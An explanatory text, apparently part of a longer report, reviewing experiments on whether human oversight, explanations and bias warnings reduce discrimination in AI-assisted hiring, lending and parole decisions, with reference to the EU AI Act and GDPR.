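### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, made such a comparison in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

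The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and measured how they performed. To imitate a job, each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. To imitate a loan, each received 100 units of an experimental currency, worth about €4. This grew to 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

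Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The screen showed the AI's overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. In one example, "Male" got two plus signs and "Female" two minus signs. The researchers told users of the fair models that relying on them would prevent discrimination, and warned users of the generic models that relying on them could lead to it. Users of the generic models therefore had much of what Article 14 is meant to provide: a statement of the system's weakness, an explanation of its output, and the freedom to ignore it.

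Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. With the fair models they showed no such preference, and with the generic ones they favoured men. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality.

The AI had this effect even though people didn't follow it closely. When it rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. A weak but consistent influence can still reverse a weak preference. If recruiters choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs, an AI that switches six of those choices to the man lowers the number to 47.

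The professionals had stated which kinds of applicants they preferred before they saw any, and these preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. This is a problem for Article 14, which mentions only automation bias, because an overseer who takes its warning seriously may trust the AI less and rely more on her own prejudices.

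The experiment may make oversight look worse than it is, because the professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants had performed. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever model they had. A recruiter who corrected the generic model's preference for men might have expected to lose money. But recruiters face a similar conflict at work. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

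In another respect the test was easy, because a real hiring system is unlikely to display minus signs beside the word "Female". Professionals who didn't correct for a bias they could see on the screen would probably do no better with a hidden one. However, the experiment can't show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who had an AI also saw its grades.

The fair models were fair only in a limited sense. The researchers had tried software that corrects for bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they removed both from the models. The models still used income, and where women earn less than men, favoring high incomes also favors men to some extent.

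### How a true explanation can hide discrimination

A proxy is a fact that lets a model treat groups differently without using group membership. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions but leaves out gender. The model gives an applicant 2 points for sufficient income and 2 for a steady job, and subtracts 2 for a past employment gap of more than six months. It approves anyone with at least 3 points. It learnt the penalty from the decisions of loan officers who distrusted such gaps, although people with gaps repay as reliably as others.

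Then 100 women and 100 men apply, all with sufficient income and a steady job. More of the women have a gap, mostly because they stayed at home with small children.

| | No gap (4 points, approved) | Gap (2 points, refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 40 |
| Men | 90 | 10 |

The bank approves women at two-thirds of the rate for men. A loan officer who opens a refused woman's file sees +2 for income, +2 for the job and −2 for the gap. This explanation is completely faithful, and a refused man's looks the same. The counterfactual is also true, since the bank would have approved her without the gap. To discover the discrimination, someone has to compare the approval rates of women and men, then check whether people with gaps really miss more payments, because the explanation of a single refusal includes neither fact.

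The loan officer sees only a reason that sounds sensible and has nothing odd to notice, unlike the clinicians who saw a heat map that highlighted areas outside the lungs.

### The same advice with different words highlighted

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested how people react to innocent-looking and suspicious explanations. Online participants read short biographies and, with AI recommendations, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's errors followed gender stereotypes, as it tended to mistake female professors for teachers and male teachers for professors.

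The researchers built two models that made the same recommendations but relied on different words. One group of participants saw highlighted words that indicated gender, another saw highlighted words related to the job, and a third saw no explanations.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither kind of explanation made people better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. The explanations did change which recommendations people rejected. Those who saw gendered words considered the AI less fair and more often went against the stereotype, for example by labelling more women as professors, whether the AI was right or wrong. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas news article, that they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people who saw job-related words, but that their overrides were no more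 accurate.

The errors nevertheless became more evenly distributed between men and women. If people change "teacher" to "professor" for five women who are professors and five who are teachers, the total number of errors stays the same, because the five professors are now labelled correctly and the five teachers wrongly. Whether this is fairer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the label decides who gets an interview for a professorship, the changes help the five professors who would have missed out, and the interviewer can identify the teachers. The more even distribution doesn't show that anyone had learnt to recognise an unfair recommendation.

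The job-related words had the opposite effect. People made more decisions that fitted the stereotype, and the gap in errors between men and women widened. The AI's recommendations were identical, so the innocent-looking explanation itself made the outcome less fair.

A company could therefore make its overseers more accepting of a model by removing every obvious reference to gender from it, even if the model's errors stayed the same. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against assuming a system is fair just because it doesn't use information that plainly indicates gender. Using such information doesn't necessarily make a model unfair either.

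### Telling people about the bias

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested stand-ins for gender using real data on small loans. They assigned each borrower an invented gender, making women more likely to repay late, and then trained models that used either the borrower's gender or the borrower's college. Some were women's colleges, so the college could stand in for gender.

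Each of the 350 participants, all members of the public, predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time. The AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a feature list.

When the list included gender, more people recognised that the AI was unfair. When it included the college instead, it did not significantly change how fair they thought the AI was. In both cases, people who saw a list accepted fewer women than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of questioning it.

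Accuracy rose with explanations, but accuracy is a poor guide here. The researchers had made women in the data repay late more often, so marking women down counted as accurate. Historical data from a biased bank could have the same effect.

The researchers then told participants that the AI had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that American guidance uses as a warning sign of discrimination. They also told some participants which colleges mostly women attended. Without feature lists, participants who received both pieces of information became more aware of the bias in the college-based model, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. When participants also had feature lists, this information made their decisions on that model's advice fairer. They needed both to know that the model was biased and to see where the bias entered each prediction.

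In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole in imaginary cases based on American court data. The participants decided without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus an explanatory chart warning of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than unaided decisions did.

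Most of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. Adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the same kind of advice alone. The bias figures on the charts were also randomly generated, so the experiment can't show whether people would use accurate warnings to correct a biased system.

The professionals in Italy and Germany were also warned, but the generic AI still shifted their choices towards men. They were told only in general terms that the AI could lead them to discriminate, whereas Goyal and colleagues gave people a measured gap and a limit to compare it with. The more specific warning might explain why Goyal and colleagues got a better result, but so might the way the professionals were paid. Nobody has tested the specific warning on professionals who earn more by ignoring it.

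### What explanations do for the person refused

These experiments measure whether explanations help the person making the decision, whereas Articles 86 and 15 are meant for the person the decision affects. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't challenge it, which lets companies escape proper scrutiny. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

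This is a strong defence, because the applicant knows things that the loan officer doesn't and that aren't in the model's data. If the bank tells a woman that it refused her because of an eight-month gap in employment that she never had, she can see at once that her file is wrong. The experiments couldn't measure this benefit, because their applicants were imaginary and couldn't read the explanation and object.

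An explanation also commits a company to an account that others can check. Dun & Bradstreet said it had weighted facts equally, and the courts could compare that statement with the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to CK.

Applicants are less able to detect discrimination through a proxy, such as employment gaps standing in for sex. A woman refused a loan because of a real gap in employment gets a true reason, but she cannot know that the bank refuses 40% of women and 10% of men. An auditor with everyone's results can see this quickly, and explanations then become more useful. If the auditor finds that employment gaps explain nearly all the refusals, she knows which rule to test against the repayment records. Article 10 of the AI Act already requires providers to examine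 their data for bias, and the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand the information they need.

Overseers can add their own bias to a model's advice, so examining the model alone would not be enough. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, giving overseers clear rules for overriding the AI, and letting them record their reasons. A bank could then compare the results of its overrides for women and men, as Allegheny County could for Black and white children.

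Without such monitoring, much depends on how persistent a refused applicant is. CK, who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month, won her first ruling in October 2019. In February 2025, more than five years later, the Court of Justice decided what kind of explanation she could demand.
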